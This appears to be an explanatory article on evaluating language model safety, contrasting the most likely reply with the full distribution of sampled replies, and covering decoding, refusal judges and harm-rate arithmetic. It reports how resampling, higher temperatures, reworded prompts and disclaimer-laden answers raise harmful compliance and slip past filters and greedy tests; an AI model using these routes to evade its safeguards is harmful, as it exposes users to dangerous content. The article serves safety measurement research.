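# Judging language model safety by the most likely reply or by the whole output distribution

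## How a model's probabilities become a reply

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model gives every possible reply to a question some probability, and a separate, much simpler procedure then picks one reply to show. This procedure usually involves chance, so the same question can bring different replies, and a model that almost always declines to help with a fraud may on rare occasions write the fraudulent email. People who test these models can call a model safe on a question when its most likely reply is harmless, or only when all its harmful replies together have next to no chance of appearing.

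### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model builds its reply to the user's text, called the prompt, one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and the reply so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, gives the standard way to turn these scores into probabilities, which is to raise *e* to the power of each score and then divide each result by the sum of all the results. This produces the next-token distribution, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so at this stage every token has some chance of coming next, however badly it fits.

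The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y* that consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The last token is a marker that ends the reply. Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick people into revealing their bank details. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.15 as the first token, "cannot" 0.9 after "I", and "help" 0.8 after "I cannot", then the reply opens with "I cannot help" with probability 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.108.

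A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A particular refusal can be very improbable as an exact string of words even when the model is almost certain to refuse, because many differently worded refusals share the probability. Judging safety requires the total probability of all replies of a kind, but there are too many possible replies to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of only twenty tokens. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that the number of sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that in practice one can learn about the distribution only by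 sampling replies from it.

### Picking the next token

A decoding method is the rule that turns next-token distributions into a reply. Suppose the reply to the earlier request for a fraudulent email can start with only three tokens: "Sorry" with probability 0.80, "I" with 0.15 and "Sure" with 0.05.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Here it picks "Sorry", computes a new distribution for the second token, takes the top token again, and continues until it picks the end marker. The greedy reply to a given prompt is always the same, unless small numerical differences between runs change which token is most likely.

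Plain sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "Sure" opens one reply in twenty if its probability as the first token is 5%. Welleck and colleagues explain that drawing token by token is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole reply from *p*(*y* | *x*). If harmful replies have a total probability of one in a thousand, plain sampling produces an average of one harmful reply per thousand draws.

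Temperature is a setting that adjusts the distribution before a token is drawn. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, making unlikely tokens more probable.

Truncated sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling always keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps more tokens when the model spreads its probability more widely.

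| Decoding method | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 2 | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% |
| Top-k with *k* = 2 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.9 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.97 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The same model, with the same scores, thus opens with "Sure" never, rarely or in one reply out of seven, depending on settings that the operator chooses after training. A reply that opens with "I" can still go on to comply, however, and one that opens with "Sure" can turn out harmless. Greedy decoding sometimes gets stuck repeating the same text, and it gives no variety, which people want in fiction or brainstorming. Plain sampling gives variety but occasionally picks a token so improbable that the text stops making sense. Temperature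 and truncation let the operator choose a balance between the two.

### Safety training and refusals

The scores come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents how the Allen Institute for AI built an open model family, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with example answers. According to the account of the Olmo recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the model learns from these to follow instructions and write well-formatted responses. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred kind more probable relative to the other. Many developers, including Ettinger and colleagues, finish with reinforcement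 learning, in which the model generates replies and a program grades them.

Developers use the later stages of training for safety. They include harmful requests among the training prompts and reward the model for refusing them. The classic result is a short sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," an example from OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Other refusals are less blunt. Besides declining outright, one safety-trained model described in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) changed the subject, asked for clarification, or pointed the user to professional help.

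Refusal is a means of avoiding harm, though, and the two are only loosely related. Yuan and colleagues describe two slightly different wordings of the same question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3, which had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, fully answered the wording that sounded technical and refused the one that sounded malicious. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without the operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives, with a penalty for unsafe content in the reply itself. A reply to a dangerous request can therefore be harmless without being a refusal.

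Safety training changes the scores, and therefore the probabilities, so that "Sorry" becomes more likely and "Sure" less likely. As long as the scores are finite, both tokens keep a positive probability, and so does any continuation of either. Safety training can make harmful replies extremely rare, but they remain possible under plain sampling.

### The judge

Counting harmful replies requires a judge, a person or program that reads each reply and labels it harmful or harmless. The crudest judge counts a reply as a refusal if it starts with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal detector of JailbreakBench, a widely used set of test requests, to a list of such openings. However, the opening may not reflect the rest of the reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a case in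 which the model declined to name a requested injection dose and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use.

Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, and they have to decide which replies count as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) has the judge label each reply as refuse, partial (some information, with caveats) or comply. Howard and colleagues take the majority verdict of three safety classifiers. A reply that helps a little, with warnings, can count as harmless under one scheme and as partial under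 Larsen's.

Judges also make mistakes, more on some subjects than on others. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two language models from different companies, asked whether each of 250 replies complied unsafely, agreed on 95.2% of them. This figure overstates how well the judges agree, because most replies were plainly safe and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and reaches 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.67. The main judge agreed better with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models fairly good at spotting violent content but generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice. The choice of judge can also change a study's main result. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model,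 the label changed between runs on 32% of harmful prompts according to one judge and on 27.3% according to another.

Such errors are tolerable when a harm is common, but when it is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, there will be about ten false alarms for each harmful reply.

Developers usually publish the judge's labels as a rate over many prompts. Anthropic reports the "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests on which the reply did not further the harm. For Claude Fable 5.1, it was 94.67% through the programming interface with no added instructions and 99.53% in the consumer app, where Anthropic's standing instructions precede the user's message. The model refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests, respectively. Because the harmless response rate averages over prompts,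 a rate of about 95% could come from a model that fails every time on 5% of the prompts or from one that fails 5% of the time on every prompt. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the distribution of replies to a single prompt.

### One harmful reply in a thousand

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful. The greedy reply is a refusal, but under plain sampling, one reply in a thousand is harmful. Is the model safe on this prompt?

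On the modal view, a model is safe on a prompt if its most likely reply is harmless. "Most likely reply" has more than one meaning, and here the greedy reply stands in for it. That reply is a refusal, so the model counts as safe on this prompt. On the distributional view, a model is safe on a prompt only if the total probability of its harmful replies is negligible, so the greedy reply does not settle the question. Whether one in a thousand is small enough depends on how many replies the model will produce and how much damage a harmful one would do.

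Testing the most likely reply shows what the model typically does, takes a single run, and can be reproduced by anyone. An operator who used greedy decoding would never serve the harmful reply to this prompt. But Scholten and colleagues observe that testers mostly rely on greedy decoding while most applications sample, and a sampled reply can come from any part of the distribution. Angell and colleagues calculate that a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce about one harmful reply a day. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would produce about a thousand.

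Few researchers defend the modal view as a principle, but it is built into the design of tests and tools. Testers who draw one reply per prompt assume that reply is representative, an assumption Larsen sets out to challenge. Howard and colleagues also come close to the modal view in their decoding method. The method runs greedy decoding first and returns the result if it is a refusal; otherwise it discards the attempt and samples at high temperature. They want to preserve the greedy refusal, and they measure success by how often it survives. If the model answers a prompt under greedy decoding, their method leaves sampling unchanged, whatever the chance of harm.

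Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

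## Three meanings of "the most likely reply"

The modal view judges a model by its most likely reply, and so far the greedy reply has served as that reply. But "most likely reply" can mean three things, and whether a model passes the test can depend on which one is meant.

The modal reply is the single complete reply with the highest probability, the *y* for which *p*(*y* | *x*) is largest. It is an exact string of tokens, so two refusals that differ only by a comma are separate replies with their own probabilities. The greedy reply is the exact string that greedy decoding produces. The majority behaviour is the kind of reply, refusal or compliance, that holds more than half of the probability. Finding it requires a judge to label replies as one kind or the other.

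### Three small trees

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Suppose a request is harmful, the opening of a reply determines whether it refuses or complies, and each opening has only one continuation unless stated otherwise.

In tree A, the model has one refusing opening with probability 0.4 and six complying openings with probability 0.1 each. Greedy decoding takes the refusing opening, and the refusal is also the modal reply. But 60% of sampled replies comply, because the six complying openings have a combined probability of 0.6.

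In tree B, the model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely continuations, all of them compliant. It gives a single refusal with the remaining probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" and complies, and most samples also comply. But each compliant reply has a probability of only 0.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0006, so the refusal is the modal reply. Welleck and colleagues class greedy decoding as an approximate search for the modal reply. The approximation fails in tree B because greedy decoding compares 0.6 with 0.4 at the first step, without accounting for the later split of the 0.6 among 1,000 replies.

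Tree C has three refusing openings with probability 0.2 each and one complying opening with probability 0.4. The greedy reply and the modal reply both comply, although 60% of samples refuse, so a greedy test makes this model look worse than it is. If the complying opening led to 1,000 equally likely continuations, each complete complying reply would have a probability of 0.0004. The three refusals would then tie as modal replies, and the model would look compliant only when judged by its greedy reply.

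| Tree | Greedy reply | Modal reply | Majority behaviour | Samples that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Refuses | Compliance | 60% |
| B | Complies | Refuses | Compliance | 60% |
| C | Complies | Complies | Refusal | 40% |
| C with 1,000 compliant continuations | Complies | Refuses | Refusal | 40% |

There is some evidence that real models resemble tree A. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, repeatedly answered open-ended questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with the token "I" for Llama and with "I" or "As" for Qwen, while almost no compliant answers did. Llama's compliant answers had more varied openings, with "The" beginning 31.2% of them and "To" 28.2%. These shares pool answers to many prompts, so they do not show how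 the openings divide on any one prompt.

The assumption that a reply's opening determines what kind of reply it is holds better for some models than for others. Howard and colleagues found that only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals, from seven models, began by complying. A refusing opening is a less reliable sign. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini of 32.8% when counting stock refusal openings, but 20.9% when a judge assessed the replies. The count was higher because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the count was lower than the judged rate (7.0% against 11.5%) because the model phrased its refusals conversationally.

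### The empty translation

Machine translation researchers encountered the gap between the greedy and the modal output years before anyone applied the distinction to safety. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, just as a chat model does with replies. Researchers usually tried to output the most probable translation by using beam search, which works like greedy decoding but keeps several partial translations at each step. Nobody knew how often either method found the mode.

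*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds the model's most likely translation. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can skip most translations. Once it has found a complete translation with a probability of, say, 1 in 5,000, it can drop every partial translation whose probability is already lower, along with all its continuations.

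Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output, or mode, was an empty translation containing only the end marker. Greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences and never produced an empty translation. It scored 29.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1. Greedy decoding translated well only because it so often failed to find the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought did not properly represent whether a translation conveys the content of the source sentence.

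Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the choice of the mode. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text similar to the training data, the different translations among these samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On less familiar Nepali and Sinhala text, they covered under 1%. The empty translation appeared for at most a third of the inputs, and for those inputs it appeared about once in 1,000 draws. The samples matched human translations well in length and word choice. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary", and that a fault in the mode is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

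The most likely outcome can be unrepresentative, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In ten tosses, the most probable exact sequence is ten heads, with a probability of 2.8%. Any particular sequence with seven heads is about thirteen times less likely, but there are 120 such sequences, and together they have a probability of 26.7%. Counting heads therefore gives a better picture of what the coin usually does than finding the most probable sequence.

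The mode can be an adequate guide for some tasks, however. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same type of network for both. A sentence has many good translations but usually only a few good corrections. In grammar correction, where the mode was adequate, the most probable output held 40% of the probability on average, and beam search with more than ten partial outputs always found it. So the mode becomes a worse guide as the number of acceptable outputs grows. This matters for safety because refusing and complying differ greatly in how many acceptable outputs they have.

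### Why rare stock outputs win

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, turned this into a general argument, in which a small set of stock outputs can beat a large set of varied ones even when the stock outputs are extremely rare. Suppose that a task has *N* good outputs, all equally likely. Someone contaminates the training data by replacing each example, with probability ε, by one of 10 bad outputs chosen at random. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad output ε/10. The bad outputs are the modes as soon as

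ε/10 > (1 − ε)/*N*, which is the same as ε > 10/(*N* + 10).

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, the threshold is one third, so the mode stays good unless a third of the data is bad. Yoshida and colleagues suppose that the abstract of a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, which lowers the threshold to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If only one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode of a perfect model is still bad, even though sampling from it produces a bad output only once in a trillion draws. Yoshida and colleagues call such bad outputs low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and it is low when a few outputs have all the probability.

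This explains the empty translations without assuming that the model has learned badly. One example is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. Their translation model gives the empty output a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The best twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", gets about 1 in 15,000. The empty output is therefore more likely than that translation, although nearly every sample would be some other string. They also found that longer sentences had an empty mode more often, because the probability of an empty output fell with length but the probability of the best real translation fell faster.

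Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact searches on language models too, including LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and two versions that were, Alpaca and Guanaco.

| Model | Inputs | Share with an empty modal output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | News sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), trained on stories | Story openings | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
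| Alpaca | The same instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same instructions | 7.7% |

Instruction training made empty modes much rarer but did not remove the problem. For another 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's modal reply was the placeholder "<nooutput>", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. When LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. The instructions that still gave Alpaca and Guanaco an empty mode were generally open-ended.

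These are small models from 2023 or earlier, without the extensive safety training of current assistants. Later exact searches are scarce. The 2024 thesis *Making the Most of your Model* returns to the subject and rejects the common belief that such searches are infeasible, but no one seems to have published the exact modes of a current safety-trained model, so the percentages may be out of date. The argument about stock and varied outputs is arithmetic, so it holds for models of any age, though how often it applies depends on the model's age.

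### A refusal can be the mode of a model that complies

Yoshida and colleagues do not discuss refusals, so applying their argument to safety requires a small inference. Refusals are often brief and formulaic, while a compliant reply to a request for a fraudulent email can take many forms. This makes the stock refusal a low-entropy distractor, though here it is the good output and the varied replies are the bad ones.

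Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in one of every million draws, always with the same sentence, and complies in the rest. Suppose also that its most probable compliant reply is 200 tokens long and that each token has a probability of 0.9. That reply has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. The refusal, at one in a million, is about 1,400 times as probable, so it is the modal reply. Under a literal reading of the modal view, this model is safe on the prompt.

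Varying the wording of the refusal would not change the result much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 phrasings replaced the boilerplate refusal in a model's safety training data. If 15 phrasings shared the one-in-a-million probability equally, each would still be more than 90 times as probable as the best compliant reply.

The example is sensitive to the probability the model gives each token. If that probability is 0.99, the most likely compliant reply has a probability of 0.13, and a stock refusal is the mode only if its probability is higher. The argument is also weaker when compliant replies are short, because a one-word answer to a dangerous question can easily be the mode.

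Refusals are not always short, either. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Despite these stock openings, one of the Llama refusals they quote is 325 tokens long, and the exact wording of a refusal that long can be as improbable as that of a long compliant reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined 3,200 replies by 16 models to harmful prompts and found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds. Refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives vary with the request, and no single one is likely to have much probability. Still, because the mode is a single string, even a small probability on one terse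 refusal can make it the modal reply of a model that normally refuses or complies at length.

An empty reply is harmless too. If LLaMA-7B's results on ordinary instructions also held for harmful ones, a model with no safety training would count as safe on most harmful instructions under the modal view.

The opposite error is also possible. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10, independently of the others. The most likely story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. The average sampled story has ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none (the paper mistakenly gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰). Misspelled stories vary so much that no single one is likely, but together they make up nearly everything the model writes.

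A safety example with this structure is a long medical answer in which each of fifty sentences has a 2% chance of a dangerous error. About 64% of sampled answers would contain at least one. If the sound wording is the most likely at every step, the greedy and modal answers are both sound, and testing either would miss the problem.

### Which meaning a defender should choose

The most literal meaning of "the most likely reply" is the modal reply, the single complete reply with the highest probability. This meaning is also the hardest to defend. A safety test that checks only the modal reply can pass a model that complies with harmful requests almost every time, and the modal reply can be an empty string. The usual ways of running a chat model aren't designed to return it. Sampling returns it only with the probability the model assigns it, and greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token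 at each step, may miss it.

The modal output can also be hard to find. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding it is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof uses the same kind of splitting as tree B. It constructs a model that writes a random candidate solution to a logic puzzle. If the candidate is correct, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one of two further tokens at random, which halves the probability of the finished output. When the puzzle has a solution, the modal output is always a correct one, so finding the mode solves the puzzle. This is a worst case, and exact search often finishes quickly in practice, but it is not guaranteed to.

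A defender of the modal reply could try excluding degenerate replies. Yoshida and colleagues showed that the most probable translation of a fixed length is nearly always fluent if that length is long enough. For safety, though, the choice of length would decide the verdict. Requiring 200 tokens would exclude every short refusal, while most useful compliance wouldn't fit in ten. Truncated sampling also changes the modal reply. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) uses top-p truncation to rule out empty outputs by setting the probability of the end marker to zero where it is unlikely. In tree B, top-p sampling with *p* = 0.5 would keep only "Sure" at the first step, which would remove the refusal that was the mode.

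The greedy reply is a better basis for judging safety because it is easy to find and does not change with temperature or truncation, which both leave the most likely token in first place. It suits an operator who serves greedy replies. For everyone else, it is one path through the tree, and trees A and C show that it can make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

That leaves the majority behaviour, which is the best choice for a defender of the modal view whose model will sample its replies. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the mode is the right choice when every output except the exact right one is equally wrong. Safety does not meet that condition, because one polite refusal is about as good as another. But if the aim is to guess what kind of reply the model will give, and every wrong guess is equally bad, the best guess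 is the most probable kind. The majority behaviour is also what people usually mean when they say a model refuses a request, and Larsen treats the majority label as the correct one for a prompt.

Judging by the majority label has three drawbacks. First, one run is no longer enough. If a model refuses 60% of the time, a single sample gives the wrong majority in 40% of tests, and the majority of eleven samples is still wrong in about a quarter. Second, the result depends on the judge. With a third label for partial compliance, there may be no majority, for instance if 40% of replies refuse, 30% comply and 30% partially comply. Third, the result depends on the decoding settings. At temperature 1, tree A complies 60% of the time, but at temperature 0.5 it refuses 73% of the time, so the majority label changes without any retraining.

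The defender also gives up the idea that one reply can represent the model, because the majority behaviour depends on the total probability of each kind of reply. For harmful replies, this total is the harmful probability that the distributional view uses, so the two views differ only in how much of it they allow. If every reply is either a harmless refusal or a harmful compliance, a model that complies in 49 draws out of 100 still passes under the majority meaning.

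## Harmful probability and what "negligible" means

Under the distributional view, the limit on harmful replies is far below 49 draws in 100. Applying this view requires an exact definition of the total probability of harmful replies and a way to decide when that probability is small enough.

### The sum and what it depends on

Harmful probability is the probability that the judge labels one randomly drawn reply harmful. To compute it exactly, one would go through every possible reply, pick out those that the judge labels harmful, and add up their probabilities:

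*H* = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*), over all replies *y* of up to *L* tokens for which *J*(*x*, *y*) = 1

Here *x* is the prompt, *p* is the distribution under the chosen decoding settings, *L* is the length at which generation stops, and *J* is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum "harmful reachability" and illustrates it with a tree of replies in which the greedy path ends in a refusal but the harmful branches have a total probability of 0.28. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability.

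Suppose a model can answer the request for a fraudulent email in only four ways, each with a different first token and a single continuation. It refuses with probability 0.90, writes a finished email with probability 0.06, writes a finished text message with probability 0.03, and gives a vague outline full of warnings with probability 0.01. The harmful probability is 0.09 if the judge accepts the outline as harmless and 0.10 if it does not. With the outline accepted as harmless, the harmful probability drops to about 0.006 at temperature 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. A model's harmful probability is therefore defined only for a given prompt, decoding settings, judge and length limit.

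The harmful probability depends on the exact wording of the prompt, which includes any standing instructions from the operator. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, had an estimated harmful probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the rewrite "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The same rewrite raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45. These figures are for the worst of the 25 rewrites, and estimates near 10⁻⁷ are rough, but an estimate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to the estimate for another.

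The length limit matters because a reply can turn harmful late. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply to a request for a Twitter thread "proving" that global warming is a hoax. The model first declines, then promises a sample with notes on its errors, and then writes the thread, so a test that stops after twenty tokens would record a refusal.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists methods for judging harm that range from searching for stock refusal phrases to measuring how closely a reply resembles three harmful reference answers. Each method selects a different set of replies whose probabilities are added up. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, therefore presents all its scores as conditional on its three judge models. Some of those judges were also among the models it evaluated.

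### Small but never zero

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never returns an exact zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a limitation and proposes a replacement that often returns zeros, but language models ordinarily use softmax. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) notes that lowering the temperature makes the distribution more peaked without producing zeros.

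Under plain sampling, the harmful probability is above zero if the judge would label any string within the length limit harmful. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call safety training support-preserving when every reply that was possible before training is still possible afterward.

At each step, truncated sampling gives zero probability to every token outside the "allowed set", a term from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022). A reply is impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the allowed set for its step, so the harmful probability is zero only if every harmful reply contains such a token.

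That harmful probability is positive tells us very little about its size. Softmax gives a token at least *e*⁻ᵍ/*V*, where *g* is the gap between its score and the highest score, and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a gap of 30 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this minimum is about 10⁻¹⁸. For a harmful reply of twenty such tokens, the guarantee is only about 10⁻³⁶¹, which no company could notice however many replies it generated. (Computers also round very small numbers, so in practice some tokens may get an exact zero after all.)

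Dutt and colleagues go further, arguing that a filter that can only examine a limited number of replies will always leave a "harm floor", and they report one in experiments. Their simplest filter draws several candidate replies and returns the one that looks least risky according to a list of keywords. With the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, the share of harmful outputs fell from 24% with one candidate to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. With the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, it fell from 42% to 28% and then 26%.

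These plateaus are real failures, but the fact that harmful replies have positive probability cannot explain them. If one reply in a hundred is harmful and a filter recognises harm perfectly, a harmful reply gets through only when all the candidates are harmful. With four independent candidates, that happens once in 100 million. A 9% plateau is more likely to come from prompts that nearly always produce harmful replies, or from harm that the keywords miss. Dutt and colleagues found that harmful replies that passed the filter typically used an educational framing or added disclaimers to usable instructions.

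### Exposure

Since zero is out of reach under plain sampling, "negligible" has to mean below some threshold. Any sensible threshold depends on exposure, the number of replies drawn over the period or population of interest. If each of *n* replies has harmful probability *p*, the expected number of harmful replies is

*n* × *p*

The chance of getting at least one takes another step. A single reply is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

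1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a harmful probability of one in a million, the two quantities grow as follows.

| Replies drawn | Expected number of harmful replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Even when the expected number of harmful replies is one, there may be none. Among a million replies, there is a 37% chance of no harmful replies, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Angell and colleagues conflate the two formulas in a footnote, where they approximate the chance of at least one harmful reply by *n* × *p* = 1. The approximation is good when *n* × *p* is well below 1, as in the first row of the table, but at a million replies it gives 100% instead of the correct 63%.

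The expected number is *n* × *p* even if the replies depend on one another, but the second formula requires independent draws. Suppose a service samples one reply and shows the stored copy to a million people. The expected number of harmful replies shown is still one, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone sees a harmful reply, and otherwise nobody does.

An operator can set a threshold by working backwards from the risk they will accept. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of any harmful reply in a million draws needs a harmful probability of at most about 10⁻⁸. If they accept ten harmful replies in a million, the probability can be as high as 10⁻⁵. The reasonable choice depends on how much damage one reply can do, which varies with the kind of harm.

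Exposure must count only the replies to which the probability applies. A service may answer two billion prompts a day, but if only one in 10,000 is the dangerous request, the relevant exposure is 200,000 replies. At *p* = 10⁻⁶, that means 0.2 harmful replies a day, or 73 a year. Exposure also depends on whose risk is at issue, so a probability that is negligible for a user can be far from negligible for the company. A user who receives 100 replies at this probability has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a harmful one, while a company that serves a million such users should expect 100 harmful replies.

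### Conversations of many turns

A chat is also a series of draws, but the draws are not independent, because the model answers each message in the light of everything that came before, including its own replies. The useful tool here is the union bound. If *p*ₜ is the overall probability that turn *t* is harmful, then for a conversation of *T* turns

chance of at least one harmful turn ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T

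*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety training for long conversations, uses this bound to show how small risks can add up. The bound holds whether or not the turns are independent. If each of twenty turns has a 0.1% risk of harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the conversation is at most 2%.

The right-hand side is also the expected number of harmful turns, which can be much larger than the chance of at least one. Suppose each of twenty turns has a 1% risk. The bound is then 20%, and if the turns were independent, the chance of at least one harmful turn would be about 18%. But if all the harm occurred in 1% of conversations, with every turn in them harmful, the expected number of harmful turns would still be 0.2, while the chance that a conversation contained any would be only 1%.

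*TRACE* also gives a lower bound. If each turn has at least a *p*ₘᵢₙ chance of a harmful reply, given that none has occurred yet, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ)ᵀ. With a minimum of 1% per turn, a fifty-turn conversation has at least a 39% chance of containing a harmful reply.

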